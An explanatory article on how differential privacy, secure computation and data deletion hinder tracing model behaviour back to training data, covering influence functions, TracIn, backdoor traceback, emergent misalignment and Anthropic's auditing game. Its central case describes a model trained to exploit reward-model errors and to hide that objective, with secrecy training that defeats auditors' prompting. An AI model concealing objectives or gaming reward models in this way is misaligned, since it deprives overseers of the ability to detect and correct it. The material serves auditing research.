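# When privacy protections for training data obstruct the auditing of model behavior

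## What auditors trace and what privacy protections hide

Auditors of machine-learning models, whether they work for the developer, a regulator or an outside research group, often try to trace a behavior back to the training examples that produced it. Those examples may include medical records, private messages or a company's internal files, and engineers have several ways to keep such records from leaking. Differential privacy adds noise so that no single record has much effect on the model. Secure computation lets servers train on data they cannot read. Deletion removes records altogether. All of these methods limit what anyone, including auditors, can learn about individual training examples.

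Auditors may try to trace a model's behavior to the training data that caused it. A developer who knows which examples caused a fault can remove or correct them and retrain the model, instead of training it to suppress a symptom. Tracing can also help establish responsibility, because training data comes from annotators, vendors, users and other AI models, and the fault may have originated with any of these sources.

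A case from 2026 shows both uses. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri investigated OLMo 2 7B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). One stage of its training used preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with the better one labeled. Before that stage, the model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor. Afterward, it often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

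Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,000 pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses in the model's internal activations matched the change in behavior. Many of the top-ranked pairs seemed to have reversed labels, with the "better" response complying with a harmful request and the "worse" one refusing. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63 percent. Swapping the labels on top-ranked pairs cut them by 78 percent but slightly reduced mathematical ability. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and leaving out the four worst cut harmful responses by 84 percent, which suggests that those four were the main source of the problem.

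According to Ai2, a model builder in such cases needs to know what changed, which examples caused it, and whether a correction would undo improvements elsewhere. Xiao and Aranguri could answer these questions because they had the preference data itself, along with checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after the faulty stage.

### Scoring the influence of training examples

Training-data attribution means scoring how much each training example contributed to a given behavior. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. An auditor trains a model on all *n* examples, trains another from scratch without one example *z*, and compares the two on a test case that shows the behavior. The comparison usually uses the loss, which measures how far a model's output is from a target output. If the target is the harmful answer and the loss on it is higher without *z*, then training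 on *z* had made the model more likely to give that answer.

Nobody does this at scale. It would take 378,000 extra training runs for the OLMo data. Two runs on identical data also differ by chance, for instance because the examples come in a different order, and that variation can easily hide the effect of a single example.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from robust statistics. Instead of removing the example, they calculate how the trained parameters would shift if the example counted for slightly more. An influence function then gives the effect of that shift on the test case:

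$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here *L* is the loss and $\hat\theta$ the trained parameters. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term is the training gradient, which has one number per parameter and gives the direction in which the loss on *z* rises fastest. Training on *z* pushes the parameters in the opposite direction.

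The middle term is the inverse of the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. The pull of *z* moves the parameters far in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but only slightly where it curves sharply, because there the other examples hold the parameters in place. Koh and Liang call this effect the "resistance" of the other training points.

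The first term, the test gradient, converts the shift in parameters into a change in loss on the test case. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that a positive score means extra weight on *z* would raise the test loss, and a negative score means extra weight would lower it. An auditor who wants to find the cause of a bad answer therefore uses that answer as the target and looks for strongly negative scores. Removing *z* changes its weight by −1/*n*, so the predicted effect of removal is the score times −1/*n*.

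The shortcut works well on a simple model. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, took the 500 training images with the largest scores for one misclassified test image, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

Neural networks are harder to handle because the derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens in practice. The Hessian may then have no stable inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual remedy, which is replacing *H* with a related matrix that has no downward curvature and adding a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal to make the inverse stable. A model with a billion parameters also has a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries, so researchers use approximations that treat each layer of the network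 separately.

These changes also alter what the score means. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, interprets influence as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it. For an auditor, a high score is a lead to investigate. Xiao and Aranguri investigated theirs by editing the data and training again, and the retraining, rather than the score, supports a claim about cause.

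TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run itself. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the fact that each use of an example moves the parameters a little, and that this small move changes the loss on the test case by a calculable amount. If the training gradient and the test gradient point the same way, the step that reduced the loss on *z* also reduced it on the test case. TracIn adds up this agreement over saved checkpoints:

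$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \,\nabla L(\theta_i, z)\cdot \nabla L(\theta_i, z_{\text{test}})$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes the parameters at checkpoint *i*, and $\eta_i$ is the step size at that point. A positive total means the example helped lower the test loss (a "proponent"), and a negative total means it helped raise it (an "opponent"). These signs are the reverse of the influence function's.

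To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues mislabeled a tenth of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. Mislabeled images tend to score high because nothing else in the data supports their labels. More than 80 percent of them were in the top fifth of the ranking. Influence functions and one other method placed fewer than half of them in the top fifth.

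A high TracIn score does not on its own show that a record was part of the training data. The formula also gives scores for examples that were never in the training set, and those scores describe the effect the examples would have had if training had used them.

Leave-one-out scores have a different weakness, which Pruthi and colleagues also point out. If the training data holds several copies or near copies of an example, removing one changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the same thing from the others. Each copy therefore scores near zero, even when the copies together caused the behavior. TracIn avoids this problem by giving each copy credit for its own training steps.

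Methods for tracing a large model's behavior to its training data are still rough. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues list approximation errors that build up over training, variation between runs, and the memory and computing time that the largest models would need. Matthew Kowal and colleagues note in *Concept Influence* (2026) that standard influence functions often pick out examples that merely share words with the query, and they propose a different way of posing it. OLMoTrace, a simpler text-search tool that Barez and colleagues also describe, searches trillions of tokens of training text for long exact matches with a model's output. It finds memorized passages but cannot explain an answer that the model pieced together from many sources. All of these methods need the training examples or something previously computed from them.

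### Backdoors and traceback

Some bad behavior is caused deliberately through data poisoning, in which someone who controls part of the training data inserts examples to make the model misbehave. The most common form is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) note in *UTrace* that a stealthy attack may require control of less than 1 percent of the training set.

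Traceback is a forensic search that starts from a bad output and works back to the training examples or data contributors that caused it. It often uses the same scores as attribution in general, but people use the results differently because a traceback report is close to an accusation. Rose and colleagues stress that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent contributor, and they judge a method by how many attackers it finds while accusing very few innocent parties.

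Poisoned training examples usually come in groups. If one percent of 50,000 images are poisoned, the model learns the same association between trigger and wrong answer from 500 images. An investigator who removes one of them and retrains will probably see no change. The distinction between one record and a group of similar records matters just as much in differential privacy.

### Differential privacy

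Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output only slightly. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Let *M* be a randomized procedure, such as a whole training run whose output is a model. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *d* and *d′* that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

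$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

The main parameter, epsilon, limits how much more likely one record can make any outcome. The limit is about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 times at ε = 8. Delta is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails, and it should be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

The privacy guarantee holds regardless of what an observer already knows. As Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) point out in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, it also holds under any later analysis of the output. An auditor who has only the model therefore faces the same limit as a thief who has stolen it.

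Fu and colleagues also describe why this is especially awkward for attribution. A leave-one-out score measures how much one record changed the result. In DP, the largest such change is called the sensitivity, and the noise has to be big enough to mask it. Auditors therefore want to measure the same quantity that DP has to hide.

Suppose, for example, that an office holds 1,000 values, each between 0 and 1, and wants to publish their mean with ε = 1. Removing or replacing one record changes the mean by at most 0.001, and this maximum change is called the sensitivity. The standard method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, which is also 0.001 here. The published figure is still useful, since a true mean of 0.412 might come out as 0.411 or 0.413.

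Suppose an observer knows 999 of the values and wants to find out whether the last one is 0 or 1. The two possible means are 0.001 apart, and the noise is about as large as that gap. The best strategy is to pick whichever mean is closer to the published figure, which succeeds about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The observer learns something, but not enough to rely on, so the record is hidden for practical purposes.

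Suppose instead that one contributor supplied 50 of the records, and that they are either all 0 or all 1. The two possible means now differ by 0.05, which is 50 times the noise scale, and the same strategy fails about seven times in a trillion. The office has added the same noise and given the same guarantee, but the noise no longer hides the group's value.

The mean is also a trained model with one parameter, chosen to minimize the squared distance to the data. An influence function applied to it predicts that removing a value *x* shifts the mean by (mean − *x*)/1,000, while the exact divisor is 999. Removing any single record shifts the mean by at most about 0.001, so the noise hides the effect of one record but not the combined effect of the 50.

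Group privacy is the weaker guarantee that DP gives for several records together. It is derived by changing the dataset one record at a time and applying the inequality at each step. After *k* steps the factor has grown from e^ε to e^(kε), so a group of *k* records has an epsilon of *k* times ε. For the 50 records above, the factor is e^50, roughly a 5 with 21 zeros, which gives no protection. Delta grows faster still, up to k·e^((k−1)ε) times its original value. Abadi and colleagues count group privacy among the strengths of DP because protection weakens gradually, rather than vanishing at once, when one person has contributed several records.

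The same weakening of protection for groups gives auditors an opportunity. They may be able to detect a block of poisoned examples, or a careless vendor's whole contribution, even when they cannot detect any single record. Detection is not guaranteed, because epsilon sets only an upper limit on what can be detected. The group of 50 was detectable because all its members pulled the mean in the same direction. Fifty ordinary records with mixed values would hardly have moved it.

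Training a neural network with DP takes more work than publishing a mean. One could train normally and add noise to the finished parameters, but nobody has a tight bound on how far one record can move them, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues add the noise during training instead. Their method, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Each step runs as follows:

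1. Draw a random sample of the training examples, with the same small chance of selection for each. Call its expected size *L*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for every example in the sample.
3. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than a fixed threshold *C*, shrink it to length *C*. Shorter gradients stay as they are.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by *L*.
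5. Move the parameters a small distance against this noisy average.

Clipping fixes the sensitivity by ensuring that no example can change the sum of the gradients by more than *C*, and the noise is set in proportion to *C*. Without clipping, one strange example could have an enormous gradient and greatly change the model. Clipping has the strongest effect on examples with unusually large gradients, which often include rare and mislabeled records that auditors would particularly like to find.

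Training uses the data thousands of times, so a privacy accountant, a calculation that runs alongside training, adds up the total privacy loss. For a run of 10,000 steps, each on 1 percent of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues' accountant gives an epsilon of about 1.26, while an older theorem gives 9.34. The training and the noise are identical in both calculations, so the lower figure comes entirely from a better proof. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that DP-SGD often reduces a model's performance significantly.

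The gap between 1.26 and 9.34 shows that a proven epsilon may overstate the real leakage. A programming error can also leave a system with less protection than its makers promise. Researchers look for both problems through "privacy auditing", which is easy to confuse with auditing a model's behavior. A privacy auditor trains models with and without a chosen record and tries to tell them apart. If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, the rate of correct detections can be at most 2.7 times the rate of false alarms. An auditor who detects the record in 30 percent of cases, with 5 percent false alarms, has a ratio of 6. That implies an epsilon of at least 1.8 and, given enough trials, refutes the claimed value of 1. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) gives lower bounds of this kind for DP machine learning. An auditor of behavior may depend on the same readable trace of one record that a privacy auditor treats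 as a defect.

### Secure computation, deletion and unlearning

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a cryptographic technique that lets several servers compute on data none of them can read. It commonly relies on secret sharing. Suppose a hospital wants to contribute the number 12. It draws a random number below 100, such as 71, and sends it to one server. It sends 41 to a second server, because 71 and 41 add up to 112, and dropping the hundreds leaves 12. Each server receives only a random-looking number. If many hospitals do this, each server can add up the shares it received, and combining the two totals reveals only the overall sum. Multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, so training a neural network this way is possible but slow.

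Rose and colleagues define MPC as revealing nothing beyond what one can infer from the output. It does not limit how much the output reveals, so a model trained with MPC may have memorized a patient's record word for word. DP limits what the finished model reveals, but the party that runs the training may see all the raw data, so some systems need both.

Deletion can mean either erasing stored data or unlearning it. When a company erases records from its disks and backups, any model it has already trained stays the same. Unlearning changes the model so that it behaves as if the chosen data had never been used. Exact unlearning produces a model with the same probability distribution as one retrained without the data, and the surest way to do this is to retrain. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters and aims for a similar result with much less computation.

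Approximate unlearning and attribution can use the same mathematics. If an influence function predicts how the parameters would shift without an example, the model's operator can apply that shift to unlearn the example, though any error in the prediction carries over into the unlearning. Conversely, *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) uses unlearning for attribution, by making a model unlearn a dataset and observing which behavior changes. This method's success depends on how well the unlearning imitates retraining, and Rose and colleagues found that two existing traceback tools imitated it poorly enough for an attacker to exploit.

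### Four places where protection can enter

A privacy measure can affect training, the release of attribution scores, access to the data, or how long the data is kept. An auditor loses something different in each case. The OLMo investigation illustrates this if we suppose that the preference pairs had been confidential.

If the developer had trained the model with DP-SGD, each pair would have left only a limited trace in it. The pairs would still be on the developer's disks, and an auditor with permission to open them could read the labels, search the text, compute gradients and retrain without the suspect pairs. DP training can, however, weaken the link between data and model that attribution measures. Fu and colleagues found that the top-ranked examples for a classifier with DP training only partly matched those for one trained without it. A block of 30,000 bad pairs is far too large for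 group privacy to protect it meaningfully, so the block could still have had a marked effect on the model.

Attribution scores can themselves leak information. A large score may reveal that a person's record was in the training set, or that it was unusual. A developer might therefore add noise to the scores before sharing them, or report only a total for each of the 20 source models. These protections can still be needed after DP training. Fu and colleagues explain that a developer scoring its own training set has to compute gradients from the raw records, and the model's privacy guarantee does not cover this second use. The need for protection also depends on who receives the scores. Sharing them with an auditor who works on the developer's premises and publishes nothing about individual records is less risky than publishing a ranking.

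If MPC or a contract prevents the auditor from seeing the pairs, the model may still carry a strong trace of every pair, but the auditor has no pairs to compare it with. Attribution then has to run inside the protected computation and release only a limited result. Rose and colleagues release a ranking of contributors and hide the scores of individual examples.

An auditor can use every method above until the training pairs are deleted. After that, the auditor still has the model and its bad behavior but can no longer compute a gradient for a missing pair. Because privacy law may require contributors to delete their data after training, Rose and colleagues' system stores compressed gradients while the data still exists, and traceback can use them later. These gradients are also a record of how the deleted data affected the model, so anyone who holds them and has promised erasure must decide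 whether to keep them.

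## Anthropic's auditing game: what access to training data was worth

Xiao and Aranguri had OLMo's training data from the start, so their work does not show what they would have found without it. A 2025 experiment at the AI developer Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, comes closer to a comparison. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model itself and a sample of its training data all succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, failed.

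### How the researchers built the model

Chatbot training often uses a reward model, a second model that scores responses in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot trained to get high scores can learn to exploit those mistakes. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that did this as a general policy, doing whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models, even when users would not want it.

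Marks and colleagues first invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even in dishes it doesn't suit, and marking down health advice that sends the user to a doctor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote 522,670 documents set in a world where researchers at Oxford had discovered these errors in 2024. The documents imitated ordinary training text such as paper abstracts, company memos and food blogs. Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on all of them. In a multiple-choice test on the fictional findings, the trained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 90 percent, compared with 42 percent for the original Haiku.

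At this point the model had learned about the errors but rarely exploited them. Further training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the 52. The model also began to exploit the other five, which appeared in the documents but were never rewarded in the later training. It did so in 45 percent of the cases where they applied, while the original Haiku happened to behave the same way in 17 percent. In a control run without the documents, the figure was only 20 percent. Because the control retrained the model without the documents, the comparison is good evidence that they were a main cause of the behavior.

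The last stage of training also taught the model not to reveal the reward-model errors. Before that stage, the model mentioned them in about 40 percent of its responses to prompts designed to get it to reveal them. Training with a heavy penalty for such mentions cut the rate to 3 percent.

### How the teams found the documents

The auditors knew none of this. Teams 1, 2 and 3, all Anthropic staff, received the model's weights and three sets of data: 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, about 70,000 chat examples, and about 10,000 high-scoring responses from the last stage. Only 0.01 percent of the pretraining text, or roughly 450 sequences, came from the invented documents. Team 4, a group of outside researchers, had access through an API, which let them send prompts and receive responses.

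To win, a team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. The correct explanation was that the model was exploiting errors it believed reward models had. The team also had to list more than 90 percent of those errors. Marks and colleagues recorded how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the errors.

| Team | Access | Route to the documents | Researcher-hours |
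|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Internal features of the model | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Odd habits, prompting, then internal features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prompting, then keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | API only | None found | More than 70 |

Team 1 used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Each feature responds to certain kinds of text, and researchers interpret it by reading the training passages that activate it most. One team member gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features active at the end of it. After almost 200 features, he reached one whose top passages were the documents about reward models. The search took 90 minutes.

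Team 2 chatted with the model and collected its odd habits. It then looked for features that were active when a response abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film. One of these features led the team to 44 chat examples in which the researchers had failed to remove the tags around the model's hidden planning notes. The team used the same tags in prompts to bring out more habits, then listed all the habits in a single prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt led the team to the documents.

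Team 3 was told not to use SAEs, and in practice it only prompted the model. Its main technique was the prefill, in which the auditor writes the opening words of a response and lets the model continue. Here the opening was a private note about what the response should not mention. Several of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the pretraining text for those terms, but first tried a fictional person's name from one of the high-scoring responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reused that name in the documents, so the search found one of them immediately. Marks and colleagues regard this as an accident of their setup and believe the planned keyword search would have worked just as quickly.

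Team 4 identified fewer than 15 percent of the habits and never found the cause. According to Marks and colleagues, the team had too many possible explanations. For example, it could not rule out that someone had trained the model directly to show each habit. The other teams could check this in the chat data, which contained no examples of some of the habits.

### How much the data contributed

After the game, Marks and colleagues tested how much an auditor could learn by searching only the training data. They already knew what to look for, so their results show what such a search could find rather than what a real auditor would have tried.

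In an embedding search, a small separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar numbers. When Team 1's sentence was the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th among the 4.5 million sequences. Descriptions of a habit often worked too, and "always writing numbers with decimal places" ranked a document first. Examples of a habit usually failed, because the wording of a chocolate recipe, for instance, resembles other recipes and not an article about reward models. SAE features could still reveal this connection, because the audited model had itself learned to link the recipe to the articles.

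The results of keyword search depended heavily on the words chosen. Half of the sequences containing "AI model" were invented documents, but fewer than 1 in 400 of those containing both "movie" and "recommend" were.

Team 1's quick success may have come more from the training data than from the interpretability tool, because the embedding search found the documents without using the audited model. But access to the data did not guarantee success. Before the game, one researcher with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 spent nine hours on a prototype of the model and found nothing.

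The game cannot measure the value of data access, because only four teams took part, and they differed in size, experience and hours worked. The successful teams also had the model's weights, which Team 4 lacked. Teams 3 and 4 are the closest comparison because in practice both used the model only by prompting it, but one consisted of Anthropic staff and the other of outsiders. Team 3 also got its best search terms from the model. An auditor with API access could in principle have found the same terms and then asked about the Oxford study, because the model would describe it and list all 52 errors when asked directly. The data gave Team 3 a quick way to check whether a strange phrase meant anything.

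Marks and colleagues also point out that the invented documents stated the model's secret openly. This made data access look more useful than it might be in a real audit. Real objectives probably arise from many sources, and keyword searches are unlikely to help if none of those sources describes the objective.

The game may also have made prompting look more useful than it is, because the secrecy training was short. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents and then applied their own secrecy training. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret or used prefills. One useful technique in the original game was to have the model complete a third-person text about why "the assistant" behaved oddly. This revealed the errors in 11.4 percent of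 attempts on the original model and in almost none on the replica. If secrecy training can block questioning this thoroughly, auditors will depend more on the data and on the model's internals.

### Tracing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a harder test of what auditors can do with training data. It occurs when training on narrow, flawed examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Auditors would not find an explanation of the behavior in the examples, and thousands of them may contribute to it.

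Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. Afterwards, about 45 percent of its answers to 44 mostly unrelated questions were harmful. The researchers ranked the training examples with an approximate influence function. They sampled ten answers to each question and contrasted the more harmful with the less harmful, instead of tracing one bad answer. This was meant to cancel out whatever the answers had in common, such as being in English.

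The researchers then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, repeating each test 12 times with different random settings. Removing the top-ranked fifth lowered the rate of harmful answers from 45 to about 40 percent. Removing a random fifth changed almost nothing, and removing the bottom-ranked fifth raised the rate to almost 55 percent. The ranking was clearly informative, but removing the top-ranked examples left most of the problem in place because the model could learn the same behavior from the rest. Training on a random 5 percent of the data was enough to produce about the full effect.

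Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples mattered more than others. The influential ones were somewhat more likely to be overconfident or plainly wrong, but selecting examples for those qualities worked less well than using the influence scores. Scores from one model also transferred poorly to another. On the career and education data, rankings from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas repeated runs of the same model mostly agreed. An auditor who has the data but not the model therefore cannot count on a substitute model to rank the examples correctly.

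Attribution can also point to the wrong examples. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues traced an answer back to training data. The answer recommended buying a weapon for revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, which matched the answer's incidental details. Their method replaces the answer in the influence formula with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil". An example then scores highly if training on it would strengthen that direction.

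Kowal and colleagues tested this on four datasets, each half sound and half flawed. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait in every case. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could produce a worse model than training on the full mixture. A faster version, which only measures how strongly each example activates the direction, scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds instead of about 20 minutes. This faster version sometimes failed completely when the flawed examples were wrong solutions to math problems, which have no obvious connection to evil.

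Researchers can count the errors of a method that traces behavior to training data by planting examples in that data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, mixed a small set of harmful examples into ordinary training data for three language models. Of the 100 examples that standard influence functions ranked highest, between 6 and 23 percent were planted, depending on the model. For TracIn the share was between 11 and 27 percent, so an investigator relying on either method would mostly have blamed ordinary data. A method that compares the models' internal representations, and the gradients of those representations, reached at least 98 percent. When the planted examples contained a backdoor, the share was about 5 percent or less for influence functions and nearly 100 percent for the new method.

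A plausible set of documents can also be misleading. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated what kind of pretraining text gave rise to internal features that make a model misbehave when amplified. The developers of the four models they studied had not disclosed the pretraining text, so the researchers instead ranked a million web documents from an open collection. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination and manipulation.

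Training on those documents did not reproduce the problem. At most 4.6 percent of answers were misaligned, and in that run about a third of all answers were incoherent. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents produced misalignment rates of up to 10.8 percent, with far fewer incoherent answers. Pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect, so the subject matter played a part, but it was not enough by itself. The test was limited because a short round of training on 1,000 documents is very different from pretraining. Vetter and colleagues also could not tell whether the four models' original training data included the documents, which access to that data could have shown.

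Some behaviors may not have a small set of causes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applies Xiao and Aranguri's method to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Removing the 60,000 top-ranked examples, twice as many as in the OLMo case, did not reduce sycophancy. The study concludes that the cause is spread throughout the data, but the result would have been the same if the ranking had missed the examples responsible.

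The case for giving auditors the data is therefore strong, but data alone is not always enough. Reading the data lets auditors reject explanations, check a model's claims and recognize a cause that a document states. When no document states the cause, they also need the model and enough computing power to retrain it. Without retraining, Vetter and colleagues might well have mistaken the villain stories for a sufficient cause.

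### If the documents had been out of reach

Marks and colleagues ran their game without any privacy protection, so we can only infer how it would have gone with such protection, based on what each team did.

Had Anthropic deleted the invented documents after training, keyword and embedding searches would have found nothing. Prefills would still have worked, because the model could recite the contents it had learned. But if the model mentioned an Oxford study, an auditor would have had no document to show that the study came from the training data rather than being made up on the spot. Auditors could still have used the chat data to rule out direct training. The Llama replica shows that better secrecy training also blocks prompting, so combining it with deletion might have left auditors with only the model's internals.

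Those internals would have been harder to interpret without the documents. Team 1 understood its feature because the passages that activated it most were the documents themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues examined their replica with an SAE that had not been trained on the documents, and found a feature that was active when the model exploited the errors. In the original Llama, however, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and to some material on machine learning. An auditor without the documents would have seen that the odd habits had something in common, but might not have guessed what it was. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

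The outcome is less clear if auditors could have queried the data but not read it. Counts of matching passages would have been enough to confirm a suspicion. For example, a team that had already heard about the Oxford study could have asked how many passages mentioned it together with reward models, and any number well above zero would have been informative. But counts would have been much less useful for making the discovery, because half of the hits for "AI model" were invented documents and someone had to read a few to notice.

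Summaries might have filled that gap. In a follow-up test, Marks and colleagues sorted the pretraining text into 1,000 clusters by similarity and had a language model name each one from ten samples. The model named one cluster "Research documenting systematic biases in AI reward model preferences". An auditor could have spotted that name in the list without opening any documents. With only 200 clusters, no name referred to the documents about reward model biases. Coarser summaries reveal less about individual records, but in this case they would also have hidden the evidence.

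Training with DP would probably have changed the game least, if the guarantee applied to single documents. If the documents were spread evenly over the errors, about 10,000 described each error, and group privacy puts no practical limit on the combined influence of that many documents. The model could still have learned the errors, though the clipping and noise of DP-SGD might have made it learn them less well. The embedding search would have found the same documents, because it doesn't use the audited model.

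A guarantee for each contributor, by contrast, would have limited what the model could learn from the invented documents as a whole if they had all come from one contributor. With a small epsilon, the model could have learned very little from them, and the auditors would have had no hidden objective to find.

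## Attribution scores from a classifier trained with differential privacy

Anthropic's game used far too many invented documents for DP to hide, but auditors often want to know which individual examples contributed to a mistake. Fu and colleagues tested how well attribution identifies such examples for a small image classifier trained with DP-SGD. Only about half of the top-ranked training images matched those for a classifier trained without noise. Privacy may not account for the whole difference, because rankings of individual examples also change considerably between ordinary training runs.

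### The overlap experiment

Fu and colleagues trained a convolutional network with about 600,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, using 50,000 images in ten classes. They used DP-SGD at three noise levels and compared each result with a model trained with clipped gradients but no added noise. They kept clipping in the comparison model because attribution scores also depend on training settings, and an ordinary model would have needed different settings. The comparison therefore does not measure how clipping itself affects the ranking, and that effect could be considerable.

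They then took a random sample of test images, scored every training image for each one, and counted how many of the 100 highest-scoring images were the same for both models. One scoring method was TracIn, which suits DP training because DP-SGD's privacy guarantee covers every saved checkpoint. A contributor could therefore use released checkpoints to score their own record without exposing anyone else's. However, releasing the checkpoints prevents the developer from using tighter privacy calculations that assume they stay secret.

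The other method was in-run Data Shapley. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's winnings according to what each player adds on average. The in-run version applies it to each training step, and its simplest form is nearly the same as TracIn. The second-order form also accounts for how an example's gradient interacts with the rest of the batch. This normally requires the other examples' raw gradients, so Fu and colleagues instead used the model's update at each step, which already contains the DP noise.

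| Noise level σ | Epsilon | TracIn overlap | Second-order Shapley overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 | 0.522 | 0.393 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 0.461 | 0.411 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0.471 | 0.406 |

An overlap of 0.522 means that about 52 of the 100 images were on both lists, so the ranking clearly survived in large part. Two random lists of 100 from 50,000 images would share 0.2 images on average. Two random lists from one class of 5,000 might be a fairer baseline, since the most influential images often show the same kind of object as the test image, but they would still share only two on average.

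The overlap barely depends on epsilon, however. At ε = 68, one record could in principle make an outcome about 3 × 10²⁹ times as likely. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) places values far above 10 well outside the range that researchers commonly regard as meaningful protection. Yet TracIn lost almost as much overlap at ε = 68 as at ε = 4, and for the Shapley method, overlap was lowest under the weakest guarantee. If the strength of the guarantee caused the loss, the overlap should have been close to 1 at ε = 68 and fallen as ε decreased.

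One possible explanation is that even a weak privacy guarantee involves a lot of noise. With 600,000 parameters, the noise that DP-SGD adds at each step is a vector about 775σ*C* long, where *C* is the clipping threshold. At σ = 0.5, that is 387*C*, a length that the clipped gradients of 387 images could reach only if they all pointed in the same direction. The network still learns because the noise takes a new random direction at each step and largely cancels out over time. But even the weakest setting may add enough noise to change the course of training, and adding more may make little difference to the ranking.

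Two runs without noise might also have disagreed. Fu and colleagues don't report a comparison between noise-free runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the drop from 1 to about 0.5 comes from DP. DP noise would explain nearly all of the drop if two noise-free runs shared 95 of their top 100 images, but very little if they shared 55.

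DP training did better in a second test, which Fu and colleagues adapted from Pruthi and colleagues' mislabeling test. As in the original, 10 percent of the labels were wrong and images were ranked by self-influence, the score of an image on itself. The models trained with DP were only slightly worse than the noise-free model at finding the mislabeled images, and the noise level made little difference.

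This test is easier, though. Under TracIn, an image's self-influence is the sum of its squared gradient lengths across checkpoints, so it is high whenever the label disagrees strongly with the model's prediction. Fu and colleagues describe training the model on correct labels and changing them afterwards, in which case the wrong labels had no effect on training. To spot a mislabeled truck, the model only has to recognize trucks, which it can learn from thousands of truck images without relying on any one of them.

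### How much rankings change without privacy

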